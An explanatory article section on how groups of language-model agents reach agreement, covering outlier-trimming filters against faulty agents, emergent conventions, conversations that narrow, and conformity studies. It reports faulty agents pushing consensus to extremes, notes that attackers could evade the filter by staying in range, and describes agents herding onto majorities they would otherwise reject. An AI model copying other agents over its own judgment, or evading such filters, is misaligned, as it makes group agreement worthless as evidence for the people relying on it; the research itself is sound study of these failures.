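Suppose five honest agents hold 10, 14, 20, 26 and 30, and two faulty agents report 0 and 50. The filter leaves 14, 20 and 26. If both faulty agents report 50, it leaves 20, 26 and 30. The remaining numbers always lie within the range of the honest agents' numbers. A number above that range could survive only if the filter had dropped two others at least as high, so there would have to be three faulty agents.

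The filter also limits the damage when faulty agents send different numbers to different agents. If each honest agent averages the remaining numbers, the results in this example lie between about 14.7 and 25.3. Their numbers started 20 apart and are now at most 10.7 apart, and further rounds bring them closer.

With the filter, the language model agents agreed in every game with two or four faulty agents at the same settings. The filter worked even beyond the theoretical limit, because it removes extremes and the faulty agents kept pushing towards them. The faulty agents did not know about the filter, and Anand and Pappas note that more sophisticated attackers could evade it by staying within the honest agents' range.

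The filter also helped when all 15 agents were honest. Dropping the six lowest and six highest numbers raised agreement from 60 to 100 per cent, so part of the benefit probably comes from leaving the agents only a few similar numbers to choose from.

Plans and written answers are harder to trim because they have no natural order from lowest to highest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this family of filters to language model answers. The receiving agent works out its own confidence in each answer, so a faulty agent gains nothing by claiming to be sure.

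### Agreement that nobody asked for

In August 2026, news reports such as *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) described large groups of agents that settled on one of two meaningless options. The research first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), and was later published in *Science Advances*.

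Half the agents start with each option. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of the others' current choices and picks the option it wants to support. The agents have no memory and earn no reward, and the prompt does not ask them to agree. Let $m$ be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option was close to

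$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The number $\beta$, which the paper calls the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet align with one another.

Suppose 60 per cent of agents support the first option, so $m = 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 2, the next agent picks that option with probability 0.69, so the majority tends to grow. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55 and the majority tends to shrink, with the dividing line at $\beta = 1$.

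Unanimity requires a stronger force. In a group that already agrees, each agent still picks the other option with probability about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ agents has about $N e^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time. This number is less than one only if $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log N$. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach agreement, but in most models the force weakens as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never agreed, even in groups of 50. The limit rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on a test of general knowledge.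 These models are now old, and the measured time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

It is unclear why the force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to agents misreading the list. In its reanalysis, agents recognised a majority of 75 per cent at every group size, but had more trouble spotting a narrow majority in a longer list. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks as lists grew. Giving agents the totals instead of a list could test the misreading explanation.

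### Conventions from pairwise rewards

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, rewarded agents for matching, but only in pairs. Two agents from a group of 24 meet at random, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Agents remember their last five meetings, and the prompt does not mention a wider group.

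The groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. In a version with two names, agents that matched in their first meeting then kept their name 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that failed to match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A name that happens to succeed therefore spreads. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that payoffs for matching are already known to produce conventions, so the agreement itself is not surprising.

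More surprisingly, groups favoured certain letters as names even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using four models and 11 word pairs. They measured each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then simulated groups that follow these probabilities.

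Chance largely decides which word a small group settles on, but it matters less as groups grow. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on one particular word in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and nearly all runs with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

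Two large enough groups built from the same model would therefore usually adopt the same convention without any contact, but groups built from different models may not. When the options were "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents chose "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on a word for two of the pairs.

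### Why some groups stall and others herd

In some of the groups above, agents herded, meaning they joined a majority because it was the majority, while other groups stalled. The studies used different models, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause, but differences between the tasks probably matter too.

With two options, one almost always has a majority, and each agent that joins makes it larger. Eight agents with random numbers from 0 to 50 usually start with no clear majority. The naming game also has many options, but its agents remember which name has just earned them points, which gives them a reason to favour it.

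Whether agents reach agreement also depends on when they act. De Marzo and colleagues let one agent choose at a time, so each responds to the group's current choices. In the integer games all the agents move at once, so two agents that each try to accommodate the other can swap numbers and still disagree. In the game of Berdoz and colleagues, the agents must also recognise that they agree and vote to stop.

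Herding is harder for a developer to detect than stalling. A stalled group produces no decision, but a group that has followed an accidental majority looks just like one that has found a good answer.

### Conversations that narrow

Groups with nothing to decide can also become less varied in what they say. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three instances of the same model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic, roles or a reward. They ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

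They converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding and measured its distance from the first block, the previous block and the same block in other runs, where a distance of 0 means the same meaning. They also measured how varied the statements within a block were and counted the different words used so far.

The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning soon stopped moving away from where it began. In the last 500 rounds, its average distance from the first block was only 0.19. In a separate comparison matched for topic and amount of text, Reddit discussions between people scored 0.14 higher on this measure than discussions between models.

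Kong and colleagues tried thirteen ways to prevent this, mostly in runs of 200 rounds:

- They changed how the models generate text, by varying the temperature, allowing longer messages, or using a method that avoids repeating earlier content.
- They removed the agents' long-term memory, made it retrieve more varied material, or rewrote the prompts.
- They changed the models themselves, by mixing different ones, using uncensored versions, suppressing the tendency to please others, or training for diversity.
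- They varied the number of agents, switched to other software for running groups, or injected random disturbances every 30 rounds.

None of these methods reliably broadened the conversation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for diversity made separate runs more different, but only because each run repeated different nonsense.

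Kong and colleagues suggest that the narrowing occurs because models keep picking up patterns from earlier text and repeating them. Conformity does not seem to be the main cause. Suppressing the models' tendency to please others reduced a measure of compliance by 58 per cent but did not stop the narrowing, and a single model talking to itself levelled off in a similar way.

These conversations narrowed but did not converge on one view, so "collapse" may be too strong a word. The variety of statements within a block fell by only 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and separate runs may resemble each other partly because they start from the same prompt. The models also drifted in different directions. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, became more detached in tone, while three other models became warmer.

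### Why agreement by conformity is weak evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each of ten agents is right 60 per cent of the time. If all ten answer independently and agree, the odds that they are right are $1.5^{10}$ to 1, or about 98 per cent. If one agent answers and the other nine copy it, the answer is still only 60 per cent likely to be right. The two groups give the same unanimous answer. (Agents that exchange decisions rationally would allow for copying, because each works out what the others' decisions reveal.)

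Majority-following can even keep a group on an option that its members would otherwise reject. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias $h$ towards one option to the earlier formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first option 69 per cent of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the second option, the formula gives a stable state in which about 94 per cent support it. For this value of $\beta$, that state disappears only when the bias $h$ exceeds about 0.27.

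The study fitted the formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the option it would not choose if it started evenly split. In one test with 50 agents, adding 35 agents with fixed opinions switched the group to the other opinion, and the group kept that opinion after they left. On other questions, the bias was strong enough to prevent this. Groups of the same model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, whichever option had the majority at the start.

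Newer models also conform, but mainly when the alternative is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose a word to complete a sentence. They asked each question 100 times without showing any other answers, then again after listing other participants' answers, which all gave the same different word.

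When the models sometimes produced that word themselves, one other participant raised the word's share of the answers by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Five had nearly as much influence as ten. Even ten participants had no effect when the word completely changed the meaning of the sentence.

The test used only ten sentences, and many of the competing words were reasonable answers. Still, the results suggest that models rely on the majority most when they are uncertain, which is also when independent opinions would be most useful. A developer who wants to treat agreement as evidence should therefore record each agent's answer before that agent sees the others'. Even those answers are not fully independent, because language models share many of their mistakes.
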